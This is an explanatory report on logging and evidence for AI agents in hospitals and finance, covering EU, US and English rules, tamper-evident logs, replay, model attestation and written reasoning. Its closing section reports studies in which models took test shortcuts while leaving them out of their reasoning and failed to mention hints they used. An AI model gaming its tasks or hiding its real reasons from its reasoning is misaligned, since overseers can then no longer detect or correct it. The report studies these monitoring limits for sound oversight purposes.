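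Six months also looks short for triage, since a patient may take longer to learn that a delay caused lasting damage. The six months are only a minimum, and the period has to suit the system's purpose. Other laws, particularly data protection law, can change it. If the hospital copies the ranking into Novak's medical record, national rules on those records apply as well. German hospitals, for example, must keep patient records for ten years after treatment ends.

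The hospital and the manufacturer each have to keep only the logs they control. Whichever of them hosts the agent probably holds most of the logs. A third company may supply the language model and hold its own copy of the prompts, as the AI providers of Robinhood's customers do. Under Article 25, as amended by the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the manufacturer and its supplier must agree in writing on the information and technical access that the manufacturer needs to comply.

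Once the duties apply, authorities will be able to ask the manufacturer for its logs. A provider or deployer that breaks these rules will risk a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller companies.

### Where the Act names emergency triage

A system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. The first is to be a product that needs an independent assessor's approval under one of the laws listed in Annex I, such as the one on medical devices, or to be a safety component of such a product. The second is to have a use listed in Annex III, where point 5(d) includes "emergency healthcare patient triage systems" along with systems for handling emergency calls and dispatching ambulances, police and firefighters.

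Point 5(d) is badly worded and can be read as covering only the "dispatching" of triage systems, which makes little sense. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) repeat this wording but clarify the intended meaning with examples. Under these guidelines, a system that prioritises patients in an emergency department is high-risk even if it makes no clinical assessment, and so is a chatbot that judges the urgency of messages to a mental health crisis service.

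Software that transcribes an emergency call and picks out keywords is outside the high-risk category because it does not classify the call. Software that schedules appointments is also outside it because it does not deal with life-threatening emergencies, but this exclusion would not cover a clinic's agent that also decided which callers needed an ambulance. The European Commission would assess linked components, including agents that work together, as one system if they jointly serve a high-risk purpose.

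Berg's power to change the list does not make the agent low-risk either, because in the Commission's reading, human involvement does not affect whether a use falls under Annex III. A provider can claim an exemption for narrow or preparatory tasks, such as showing rescuers casualties' locations and body temperatures without ranking them. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people, and ranking patients based on their health probably counts as profiling.

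A hospital that uses a general-purpose agent to rank emergency patients changes the agent's intended purpose. The European Commission notes that this can make the hospital subject to a provider's obligations, in which case it would have to build the logging itself. The original developer must normally help by supplying technical documentation, information about known failure modes and access for testing. The developer is exempt if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

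The guidelines appeared on 19 May 2026, and the Commission had apparently not adopted a final version by early December. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

### Which date applies to a triage tool that is a medical device

The duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, and those for Annex I systems a year later. The amending regulation, which took effect on 27 July 2026, moved the start to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems.

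Novak's agent may belong in both lists. It judges urgency from symptoms and measurements, so it is probably a medical device, and EU law puts most software that informs diagnosis or treatment in Class IIa or above. Devices in those classes need an independent assessor, known as a notified body. Nils Lölfing, a lawyer quoted in *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* (Eglovitch, 2026), says that devices from roughly Class IIa upwards are high-risk through the Annex I route.

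The later date probably applies to this agent. According to the European Commission, a triage system that meets the Annex I conditions will be classified under that route, and the Annex III route applies to triage systems that are not medical devices. Treating the two routes as alternatives also fits the amended Act's assessment rule, under which a system covered by both lists follows the procedure in the device law.

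But the wording could also support the earlier date. Another paragraph of the guidelines says that triage systems which are devices shall "also" be high-risk under Annex I, which suggests that they are already high-risk under Annex III. In *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke reads the two routes as applying at the same time. On that reading, the duties would start in December 2027. The amended rule on assessment specifies which procedure to follow but does not mention the date.

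The recording requirements also depend on who makes the tool. Mondaq's *EU guidance details how technical and clinical standards converge* reports that, under joint guidance from the EU's AI Board and Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG, 2025), devices that hospitals make for their own use are not automatically high-risk. They could still be high-risk as triage tools under Annex III.

| Version of the ranking agent | Route | Start of the logging duties |
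|---|---|---|
| Orders the list without clinical assessment and is not a medical device | Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Medical device that needs a notified body | Annex I, and arguably Annex III | Probably 2 August 2028 |
| Medical device that a hospital builds for its own use | Annex III | Probably 2 December 2027 |

The manufacturer's agent therefore probably gets eight months longer to comply than a simpler tool with a smaller clinical role. A hospital that wants to avoid the legal uncertainty could ask for a contract that provides Article 12 logging from December 2027.

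Many tools will have longer to comply. If the manufacturer lawfully sells one unit before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same product without meeting the high-risk requirements until it significantly changes the design. Replacing the agent's language model may well end this exemption, which gives the manufacturer a reason to keep using an old one. For systems intended for public authorities, which may include some public hospitals, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

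### The missing standards on logging

The EU leaves much of the detail to technical standards. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, meaning a European standard that the Commission has listed in the Official Journal, is presumed to comply with the part of the Act that the standard covers.

Two draft standards deal directly with logging. The international ISO/IEC 24970 covers logging in AI systems, and the European prEN 18229-1 covers logging, transparency and human oversight. Neither was finished at the end of 2025, and in July 2026 the European Union still cited the late arrival of standards as a reason to postpone the high-risk duties. A manufacturer designing a triage log before then had no harmonised list of fields to follow, and might have had to rebuild its log once the standard appeared.

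Manufacturers of medical devices must also comply with both the AI Act and device law. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the amendment requires the Commission to request standards covering both, so that a company can follow one set. The Commission has until 1 August 2027 to publish guidelines on applying the two laws together. Its guidance on monitoring products after sale is due by 2 September 2027, only three months before the first compliance deadline.

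By 2 August 2027 the Commission must also specify where device law already gives equal protection, so that the overlapping duties in the AI Act can stop applying. It may limit Articles 12 and 19, but not Article 26. A hospital could then have to keep logs even though the manufacturer no longer had to build logging into the product. This is unlikely for triage, because EU device law has no general duty to record each output automatically and so has no obvious equivalent to Article 12.

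### Credit scoring, fraud detection and trading under the same Act

Annex III includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, so a bank's credit-scoring agent has the same legal status as the hospital's ranking agent, and Article 12 will apply to it from 2 December 2027. According to the European Commission, Annex III does not cover systems that score only companies. It does include systems that assess risk or set prices for life and health insurance.

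The agent that investigated M. Cole's payments did not assess creditworthiness, so the Act's exception for fraud detection makes no difference to it. Annex III does not list trading either, and MiFID II's rules on order records cover it instead.

Articles 19 and 26 require financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance to keep the logs of high-risk systems as part of the documentation they already hold under financial services law. A bank therefore doesn't need a second archive with different rules, but its credit-scoring system must still meet the logging requirements of Article 12. The provision doesn't extend the logging duty to trading or fraud-detection agents, because it covers only high-risk systems. Hospitals have no equivalent provision for storing logs.

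### The arguments for and against the EU delay

Supporters of the delay can point to missing institutions as well as missing standards. Several member states were late setting up the authorities and assessment systems that the Act relies on. The codes that define what a notified body is qualified to assess have only just added agentic AI, under emerging technologies. Bodies that already assess medical devices may check AI requirements under certain conditions, but they must apply for designation under the Act by 28 January 2028. If the duties had started on time, a manufacturer with a finished product might have found nobody qualified to approve it.

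The Commission had proposed that the duties start once it confirmed that standards and other support were available, or by a final deadline at the latest. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, rejected this and chose fixed dates. Fixed dates make planning easier for hospitals and manufacturers, but the duties could start before the standards are ready.

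The main argument against the delay is that hospitals are already buying such tools. The delay lasts 16 months for systems in Annex III. During that time, the Act will not require anyone to keep the evidence of rankings like Novak's, and a hospital cannot recover that evidence later if no one kept it. Manufacturers can also use the extra time to sell a first unit and qualify for the exemption for existing products.

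Other laws reduce this risk. Device law requires manufacturers to monitor their products and report serious incidents, and hospitals must keep medical records. But a near miss such as Novak's may not lead to an incident report, and the medical record may contain only the nurse's decision.

The case for delay is strongest for outside assessment, which cannot work without assessors, and weaker for logging. A hospital does not need a harmonised standard to store the time, the model version, the ranking and any correction, and Nian and colleagues' Aegis shows that software can log an agent's calls with little delay. The EU could have started a basic logging duty on time and added detailed fields later. But early logs in different formats would have been harder to compare, and hospitals might have stored more private data than the final standard requires.

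A separate reform could matter more for medical devices than the delay. In December 2025 the Commission proposed regulating medical AI mainly through device law. Parliament wanted the 2026 amendment to take a similar approach to all products, but the final text did so only for machinery, whose makers no longer have to follow Articles 12, 19 and 26 directly. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee largely kept the Commission's proposal for devices.

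The regulatory consultancy Donawa reports that MedTech Europe, which represents device makers, argues that device law is already rigorous and that a second set of rules adds cost and slows patients' access to new technology. *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) reports that TÜV-Verband, the association of German testing companies, warned against removing devices from the AI Act. Both groups have a commercial interest in the outcome. The important question for traceability is whether the new device rules would include a logging duty as specific as the one in Article 12.

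### HIPAA's audit controls in the United States

If Novak's hospital were in Ohio, its main logging duty would come from the security rule under HIPAA, the US law on the privacy of health information. The rule applies to most hospitals and to contractors that handle patient data for them. Its audit controls standard requires them to record and examine activity in any information system that contains or uses electronic health information. They must also review records of that activity regularly and give each user a unique name or number.

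For Novak, the log might contain these entries:

- 18:41: the ranking agent's account opened Novak's record.
- 18:46: L. Berg's account opened Novak's record.

These entries would help identify an employee who read a neighbour's file, the kind of problem the rule addresses. They would not show that the agent ranked Novak ninth or which measurements it used. As with R. Shah's trading agent, someone reading the log can distinguish the agent's actions from an employee's only if the agent has its own account. The rule predates AI agents and does not clearly treat them as users.

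HIPAA does not specify which events to log, so a hospital could keep a detailed record of who opened each file but no record of what its AI recommended, and still comply. HIPAA also does not specify how long to keep the raw log. It requires policies and certain other documentation to be kept for six years, but it is debatable whether that includes every log entry. If the hospital does keep the AI's ranking and uses it to make decisions about Novak, HIPAA's privacy rule generally gives Novak a right to a copy.

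### How the FDA treats triage software

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device unless an exemption applies. Congress exempted some decision-support software in 2016. To qualify, the software has to meet four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns such as a heart trace.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's history or a clinical guideline.
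3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. The professional can independently review the basis for its recommendation and does not have to rely mainly on the software.

The ranking agent could meet the first two criteria if it reads only notes and single measurements. The fourth is the hardest to meet. In guidance revised in January 2026, the FDA relaxed its approach to software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. But it does not exempt software for urgent decisions, because a clinician may not have time to examine the reasoning. Berg had six minutes and 13 other patients, so the FDA would probably regard the agent as a medical device.

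Software that moves suspected stroke cases to the front of a radiologist's queue is also a device, because it analyses scans. The FDA authorised the first such product in 2018. An agent that advises patients directly, as Reyes's did, cannot use the exemption either, because the exemption covers only support for professionals.

If the tool is regulated as a medical device, the law requires more records, but few of them concern individual patients. The manufacturer has to document the design, testing and changes, and investigate complaints. To update a model regularly, it can ask the FDA to approve in advance a plan that describes the permitted changes and the tests for each. Stand-alone software of this class also has to carry a version number in its product identifier. An investigator could therefore learn how version 2.4 differed from 2.3, but the hospital would not have to record which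 version ranked Novak.

Hospitals have ten working days to report a death that a device may have caused or contributed to, and they must report serious injuries to the manufacturer. Manufacturers generally have 30 days to report a death or serious injury to the FDA. They must also report malfunctions that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if they recurred. Ranking Novak ninth might count as a malfunction, but the manufacturer can report it only after learning of it, and hospitals do not have to report malfunctions that caused no harm.

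### The hazard log and safety case in England

The National Health Service (NHS) in England has two standards for the clinical safety of health software. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers and DCB0160 to the organisations that install and use the software. Manufacturers and user organisations must each appoint a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician with suitable training, to oversee the safety work. The standards cover ordinary health software as well as AI and apply alongside UK law on medical devices.

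Both standards require a hazard log, which lists how the software could contribute to patient harm, how serious and likely the harm would be, and what reduces the risk. For the ranking agent, one entry might look like this:

| Part of the entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The agent ranks a patient with a heart attack too low |
| Possible causes | Unusual symptoms, a missing measurement or another patient's data |
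| Possible harm | Late treatment, leading to heart damage or death |
| Controls | A nurse reviews every ranking, and patients with chest or jaw pain get a heart test regardless of rank |
| Evidence | Tests on past cases, and monthly checks that nurses are reviewing the list |
| Remaining risk | Severity and likelihood once the controls are in place |

The safety case is an argument, based on the hazard log and other evidence, that the software is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. The manufacturer writes one for the product and the hospital writes another for its own department. The hospital's version matters because the manufacturer may have assumed that a nurse reviews every ranking, while the hospital has one nurse for 40 patients at night. The manufacturer and the hospital both have to reconsider the risks when the software changes.

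A hazard log records anticipated hazards rather than events as they happen, so it would show that someone had foreseen a case like Novak's, but not that the agent ranked Novak ninth at 18:41. The manufacturer must also keep a log of safety incidents, which would include this incident only if somebody reported it.

The standards can still lead a hospital to keep better traces. If its safety case relies on nurses to correct bad rankings, the hospital needs evidence that they do, which it could get by recording the original rankings and the nurses' changes. The clinical safety officer could then see how often nurses moved patients with jaw pain up the list and ask the manufacturer to investigate. This gives the hospital a specific reason to keep each field, whereas Article 12 gives only general reasons. But the hospital could instead observe its nurses occasionally, and the standards would not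 clearly forbid that.

### What each regime requires

In the table, "requires" means that the rules explicitly mandate the item. "Implies" means that no rule mentions the item, but the hospital or manufacturer would find it hard to comply without it. The EU column assumes that the AI Act's duties have taken effect, and the FDA column assumes that the agent is a medical device. The classifications are an interpretation of the rules.

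| Item | Novak's case | EU AI Act | HIPAA security rule | FDA device rules | NHS standards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who | The agent, then L. Berg | Implies | Requires for users of health data | Leaves out | Leaves out |
| What | A ranking, then a change | Requires for relevant events | Requires for activity in systems with health data | Leaves out, except in incident reports | Leaves out, except in incident logs |
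| When | 18:41 and 18:47 | Implies | Implies | Leaves out, except in incident reports | Leaves out, except in incident logs |
| Model version | 2.4 | Implies | Leaves out | Requires for the product, not for each patient | Implies for the safety case, not for each patient |
| Input | Nurse's notes and measurements | Implies | Leaves out | Leaves out | Leaves out |
| Output | Ninth of 14 | Implies | Leaves out | Leaves out | Implies, if the safety case relies on nurses' corrections |
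| Human override | Moved to second | Implies | Leaves out | Leaves out | Implies, if the safety case relies on nurses' corrections |

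## Whether an agent's log can be replayed or proved genuine

Suppose E. Novak's case leads to an inquiry and the hospital produces its log. A sceptic could argue that someone edited the 18:41 entry afterwards, or that the manufacturer's server ran a cheaper model than version 2.4. A rerun might rank Novak third instead of ninth. If the agent recorded a reason for ranking Novak ninth, that reason may not have affected the ranking. Tamper-evident logs, replay, proofs of which model ran, and the model's written reasoning can each help with some of these disputes.

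### Tamper-evident logs

In a hash chain, each entry stores a hash of the previous entry, which is a short code that changes if that entry changes. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system that approves or blocks agents' tool calls and computes each log entry's hash from the previous hash, the entry's number and its contents. Novak's log might look like this, with invented hashes shortened from 64 characters to four.

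| No. | Entry | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18:41 Agent ranks Novak ninth of 14 | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | 18:47 L. Berg moves Novak to second | 7c1e | b452 |
| 3 | 18:50 L. Berg orders a heart test | b452 | 09fa |

If an employee later changes "ninth" to "second" in entry 1, that entry's hash changes from 7c1e to, say, e3d0. The employee can replace the hash stored in entry 1, but entry 2 still contains the old one. To hide the edit, the employee has to recompute entry 2 and then entry 3.

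Someone who controls the whole log can rebuild the chain in moments, and the result will look perfect. *aiAuthZ* therefore lets operators store the latest hash where nobody can overwrite it. If the hospital had sent the hash 09fa to an outside company that night, the rebuilt chain would end in a different hash and the company could prove that the log had been changed. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) also warns that an operator who runs such a log alone still has to be trusted. Nian and colleagues rank digitally signed logs above hash chains because a third party can check a signature without relying on the original system. But an operator who holds the signing key can also sign a rewritten log.

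Even if the inquiry needs only Novak's ranking, the hospital would have to produce every later entry in a million-entry hash chain to show that the ranking belongs to it. Those entries would include other patients' data. A Merkle tree avoids this. The software hashes each entry, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats until a single hash, the root, remains. Each round halves the number of hashes, so twenty rounds are enough for a million entries (2^20 = 1,048,576).

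To prove that Novak's entry is in the log, the hospital supplies the entry and the neighbouring hash from each round, about 20 in all. The inquiry combines them in order and checks that the result matches the root held by the outside company. Twenty hashes of 32 bytes total 640 bytes, and a log twice as long needs only one more hash. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, works this way. *Right to History* (2026) cites an earlier log design that needed 3 KB of proof for 80 million events.

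These methods add little overhead. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a recorder designed to add less than a millisecond per event and to send hashes to an outside ledger in the background. The methods also allow some deletion. In *aiAuthZ*, the operator can erase an entry's encrypted contents after the retention period without breaking the chain, because the chain covers a hash of the contents. The record still shows that the agent acted and what the system decided, but nobody can read the details.

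A hash chain shows that nobody has altered an entry since an outsider received the hash, but not that the entry was true when the agent wrote it. Knight marked many short sales as "long", and a hash chain would have preserved those false labels. A chain also doesn't reveal events that the agent never recorded, since it links only the entries that exist. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) therefore calls for auditors to check a log's completeness separately, against a record that the agent does not write.

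Approval records are especially vulnerable because the agent's own software often writes them. In the portfolio example, a bug could have made the software log "R. Shah accepted" at 09:14:40 without showing Shah anything. In Zhao's invented case, a firm claims that a person approves every external email. For one email, the agent's log contains a confirmation from its chat window, and the mail server recorded the delivery. But the separate server that issues permissions has no approval for that recipient and attachment.

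If the permission server's log is complete, this one email disproves the firm's claim. To confirm the claim, an auditor would have to match every external email to an approval. A trading firm could similarly compare its agent's log with the exchange's order record, which the agent cannot edit.

### Replay

Replaying a run means giving the agent the recorded inputs again and comparing the results. Conventional software normally gives the same answer each time, but a language model may not.

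A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives each possible next token a probability and usually picks among the likely ones at random. A setting called temperature controls the randomness, and at zero the model always takes the most probable token.

Answers can vary even then, because computers round numbers as they add them. A computer that kept only three digits and added 100, 0.4 and 0.4 from left to right would round 100.4 down to 100 twice and end with 100. If it added the small numbers first, it would get 0.8, then 100.8, which it would round to 101. A server processes several customers' requests in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of addition. If two tokens are almost equally probable, the small rounding difference can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the answer may then diverge.

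A customer's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is. *LLM Output Drift* (Khatchadourian and Franco, 2025) cites a test in which a model with 235 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) gave 80 different answers to 1,000 identical requests at temperature zero.

Engineers can prevent this by fixing the order of addition, though the server then runs more slowly. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the company Thinking Machines Lab obtained 1,000 identical runs in 2025 but lost about 61.5% of the server's throughput. Another team later cut the loss to about 34%. The system described in *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as a standard server, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for existing deterministic modes.

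*Vosti* (2026) reports mismatches in the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running models, when other aspects of the processing changed, even though these modes are meant to give identical results. *LLM-42* (2026) proposes generating tokens at normal speed, checking them with a fixed calculation and redoing any that differ. An operator could then limit the extra computation to requests that need to be repeatable.

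A firm that runs its own model can use these methods. The trading agents in *Who Should Be on the Panel?* (2026) ran on a local model with deterministic settings and gave identical replies to identical prompts in over 99.8% of calls made weeks apart. A firm that rents a model usually can't control how the provider batches its requests, and the provider may have retired the model by the time of a dispute.

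#### How consistently models and agents repeat financial tasks

Khatchadourian and Franco of IBM tested five models on three financial tasks, such as answering questions about banks' annual reports, and ran each test 16 times. At temperature zero, two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters gave identical outputs every time, while the much larger GPT-OSS-120B did so in only 12.5% of runs. They concluded that small models suit regulated work better. But five models are too few to establish a rule about size, and *Detent* has since made a 70-billion-parameter model's output independent of how requests are batched. The way a server runs a model may affect repeatability more than the model's size does.

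An agent can vary between runs in which tools it uses as well as in what it writes. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) analysed 2,957 runs on invented compliance alerts and data errors. Claude Sonnet 4 reached the same decision in all three runs in 84% of data-error cases, but called the same tools in the same order in only 26%.

In one case, a trade had a negative price. The agent quarantined the record in all three runs but called the tool that refers a case to a person in only one. A bank that compared only the decisions would have found perfect agreement, although nobody would have received a referral in the other two runs.

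Khatchadourian repeated the exercise in July 2026 with newer models and a fuller record of each run (*DFAH-Bench*, 2026). The percentages are the share of runs that matched the most common version for their case. With three runs per case, the lowest possible score is 33%.

| What had to match | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision | 95.1% | 94.2% |
| Tools and their order | 69.4% | 66.9% |
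| Tools, order, inputs and results | 51.5% | 45.0% |

Some of this variation is harmless, such as different wording in a note to a colleague, but some of it changed the evidence. In three runs of one case, Claude Sonnet 5 called the same tools in the same order and reached the same decision. In one run, however, it used a different search term and found no history, while in the other two it found a record of 50 earlier cases.

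Agents also produce inconsistent results on research and trading tasks. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), agents judged three times whether the same simulated investment returns were predictable. When the returns were unpredictable, all three verdicts agreed in 80% of samples for Opus, 85% for Sol, 70% for Terra and 45% for the smaller Qwen3-32B. Three coin tosses would agree 25% of the time. With only 20 samples, the differences between the first three models may be due to chance.

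*AlphaForgeBench* (Zhang, You and colleagues, 2026) found that models acting as traders produced different sequences of orders from the same market data, even at temperature zero. Some bought immediately after selling, despite instructions to wait. The paper suggests having the model write a trading strategy as ordinary code, which a conventional program then runs. An investigator can rerun that code exactly, although the strategy the model writes is still unpredictable. This would suit the rule for rebalancing client 4471's portfolio, but not an agent that has to interpret each day's news.

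The number of reruns affects the result too. Khatchadourian gives the example of a system that chooses one answer 90% of the time and another 10%. Three runs will all agree about 73% of the time, but eight will all agree only about 43%. A supplier could therefore make an agent look more consistent by testing it fewer times.

#### Why a repeatable answer can still be wrong

If the firm reran client 4471's agent on the recorded inputs, the agent would probably propose the same mistaken sale, because the database would still contain the old mandate.

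A system can also be perfectly consistent because it does very little. In *Replayable Financial Agents*, a text-only version of the Granite model never looked up a customer or checked a sanctions list, yet it made the same decision in all eight runs of each of the 50 compliance cases. The study's software also recorded "investigate" whenever it could not find a decision in a model's answer, so this default may explain some of the agreement.

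*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), citing an earlier version of the study, reports that models with 7 to 20 billion parameters were almost perfectly repeatable but only 20% to 42% accurate. The accuracy figures are uncertain because, as *DFAH-Bench* acknowledges, nobody has independently judged the correct answers to its compliance and data tasks.

Replay can also miss gaps in the log. For *DFAH-Bench*, Khatchadourian deleted the first tool call from the records of 48 runs. The records still agreed perfectly with each other because they all lacked the same call. Comparing them with a separate record from the program that ran the tools revealed all 48 omissions.

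*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) found that agents were right 90.2% of the time in conditions where they chose their tools consistently, and 61.2% of the time in other conditions. Differences in the inputs they gave those tools had no clear link to success. Even when agents used the same tools, the wording of their answers matched exactly less than 5% of the time. Inconsistent tool choice is therefore a reason to review an agent's work more closely, although an agent that chooses consistently may still be repeating an error.

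Anyone planning a replay also has to decide how to handle the agent's tool calls. If the portfolio agent looks up prices again, it gets today's prices and may reasonably propose a different trade. The firm can supply the recorded prices instead, but the agent may request data it did not request the first time, which the log will not contain.

### Proof of which model ran

The entry "version 2.4" in Novak's log is only the manufacturer's unverified claim. A provider can save money by quietly running a smaller or more compressed model than the one it advertises. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reviews ways to detect this.

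#### Attestation by secure hardware

Some processors can run software in a protected area that the server's operator cannot read or change. The chip computes a hash of the software it loads there, and that software can compute a hash of the model. The chip then signs both hashes with a secret key that its maker installed. The hospital checks the signature with the maker's public key and compares the model's hash with that of the version it tested. If the signed message also covers the request and the answer, the hospital can link the model to Novak's ranking.

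This method is fast enough for everyday use. In 2024 benchmarks of Nvidia's H100 chip, the secure mode slowed most requests to language models by less than 7%, and a model with 70 billion parameters hardly slowed at all.

Xia and colleagues point out that the hospital has to trust the chip's maker and the design of the protected area. In October 2025, researchers used equipment that cost less than $1,000 to extract signing keys from servers, in an attack they called TEE.fail. The attack requires physical access to the server, which an outside hacker rarely has but a dishonest operator does.

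#### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof replaces trust in a chip with mathematics. The provider proves that a particular model produced an answer from a particular input, without revealing the model's parameters. It works roughly like this:

1. The provider publishes a commitment to the model, a short code that fixes every parameter. The provider cannot later substitute another model without detection.
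2. Software rewrites the model's calculation as equations in whole numbers. It handles functions that are hard to write this way with a table of permitted inputs and outputs.
3. The provider proves that it knows values for every intermediate step that satisfy all the equations. The checker sets random challenges, which a provider with false values would almost certainly fail.

Most of a language model's computation consists of very long sums. A method called sumcheck reduces a sum of about a million terms to 20 short rounds of challenge and reply, so the checker doesn't have to repeat the addition.

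Checking a proof takes milliseconds to seconds, but producing one is slow. AI chips are built for short, imprecise numbers, whereas proofs use exact and often much longer ones, and they must account for every intermediate value. Xia and colleagues compiled these figures:

| System | Model | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds for one pass over 2,048 tokens |
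| DeepProve | GPT-2 (124 million) and Gemma 3 (270 million) | 0.34 to 0.94 seconds per token |
| Attestable | Gemma 4 (31 billion) | 0.019 seconds per token |

The systems ran on different hardware and at different levels of security, so the times are not directly comparable. A model needs a new pass for each token it writes, and *DiFR* (2025) cites an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer one pass at a time with zkLLM would take 18 days. Newer systems such as DeepProve avoid this by proving the whole answer together.

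Attestable's speed of 53 tokens a second would be practical for a triage agent. But the largest model in the comparison has 31 billion parameters, which is still small next to the leading commercial models. Proving how a model was trained is slower still. For models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, proving one step of fine-tuning (further training for a particular task) takes two to four minutes, about a thousand times as long as the step itself.

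*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a faster but less thorough alternative to a full proof. The provider commits to all the intermediate values but reveals only those along one path through the model. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the commitment takes about 6 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full zkLLM proof. Each check covers only a small part of the calculation, so it could miss cheating elsewhere.

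#### Statistical checks

A checker with its own copy of the model can rerun the request and compare the numbers inside the model, or the tokens it chose, with the provider's. Rounding causes small differences even when the provider is honest, so the checker first measures how much honest runs vary and flags only larger differences. In the *DiFR* tests, such a check could detect a heavily compressed model within about 300 tokens of output.

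The check needs no special hardware, and rerunning a finished answer takes less computation than generating it. But the check gives a probability rather than a proof, and a slightly altered model may pass. It also requires the model's parameters, which commercial providers keep secret. The hospital could check an open model itself, but for a closed one it would have to rely on the provider or an auditor the provider trusts with a copy.

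Any of these methods would let the hospital show that version 2.4 ranked Novak ninth, even if every rerun gave a different rank. The hospital would still not know whether ninth was reasonable, or whether the agent had received the right patient's measurements.

### Written reasoning as evidence

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Because this text reads like an account of why the agent acted, it is tempting to use as evidence, and it can be useful. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* found that reading a model's reasoning exposed cheating on programming tasks far better than looking only at its actions and outputs, and that a weaker model could do the reading.

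But a model's training can change what it writes. In October 2026, Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, presented Google's safety work on a new model. It included an account of a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. A shortcut here is a way of earning a good score without doing the task properly. The full report, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon*, describes this as a small run that did not contribute to any released model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main results:

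- Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less common in the reasoning.
- Signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves became 26% more common.
- The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start and 1,260 at the end, the same 26% rise. The number of shortcuts mentioned in its reasoning would have fallen from 888 to about 801, while the number left out would have risen from 112 to about 459. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving.

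In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them. Google cites this as a reason not to penalise what models write in their reasoning. OpenAI's 2025 paper had similarly concluded that, under strong pressure, models learned to hide their intentions and continued to cheat.

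A model's written reasoning can also be incomplete without any such penalty. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) tested models on questions with and without a hint at the answer. A model that changed its answer to match the hint had probably used the hint, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in only 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models are now old, but an investigator can run the same test on a current agent, for example by giving it D. Reyes's case with and without the mother's remark.

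Newer models may write down less of their reasoning. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), which reposts a TechCrunch report, describes a technique called "recurrent depth" that lets OpenAI's Astra model do some of its reasoning outside the usual sequence of written steps. Some models can also control what they write, and Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than any other current model on a test of this ability.

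Storing the reasoning costs little, though some providers give customers only a summary of it. The reasoning can help a reader find a possible error, such as a misread date or the wrong patient's name. A link from a claim to its source, as in LEDGER's graphs, is better evidence because the reader can check the claim against the source.

### Which disputes these methods could settle

| Method | Altered record | Wrong model | Unrepeatable result | False explanation |
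|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident log | Yes, if an outsider holds the latest hash | No, because the version is only a label | No, but it protects the inputs needed for a rerun | No |
| Replay | Rarely, because a mismatch may be normal variation | Only if the model runs deterministically and the checker has a copy | Yes, by measuring how often the result recurs | Partly, by changing an input and comparing the answers |
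| Proof of which model ran | Yes, for the inputs and outputs that the proof covers | Yes, or probably for a statistical check | Partly, by showing that the model did produce the result | No |
| Written reasoning | No | No | Partly, by suggesting where two runs diverged | Only if the model admits the real reason |

Regulators come closest to requiring tamper-evident logs. Under Regulation 2017/565, European investment firms must store records so that nobody can secretly alter them and anyone inspecting a correction can see the original. HIPAA requires US hospitals to protect electronic health information from improper changes, and Rule 17a-4's audit-trail option requires brokers to preserve every edit. None of these rules specifies hash chains. Article 12 of the AI Act requires automatic logs but does not mention tampering. Zhao cites an unfinished draft from the Internet Engineering Task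 Force, an internet standards body. The draft would require tamper-evident audit records for agents, but it creates no legal duty.

Khatchadourian and Franco argue that financial firms must be able to reproduce an AI's decisions months or years later. They cite the Financial Stability Board's call for "consistent and traceable decision-making" and a US derivatives regulator's demand for proper documentation. Neither clearly requires a rerun to give the same answer, and a firm could meet both with a good trace.

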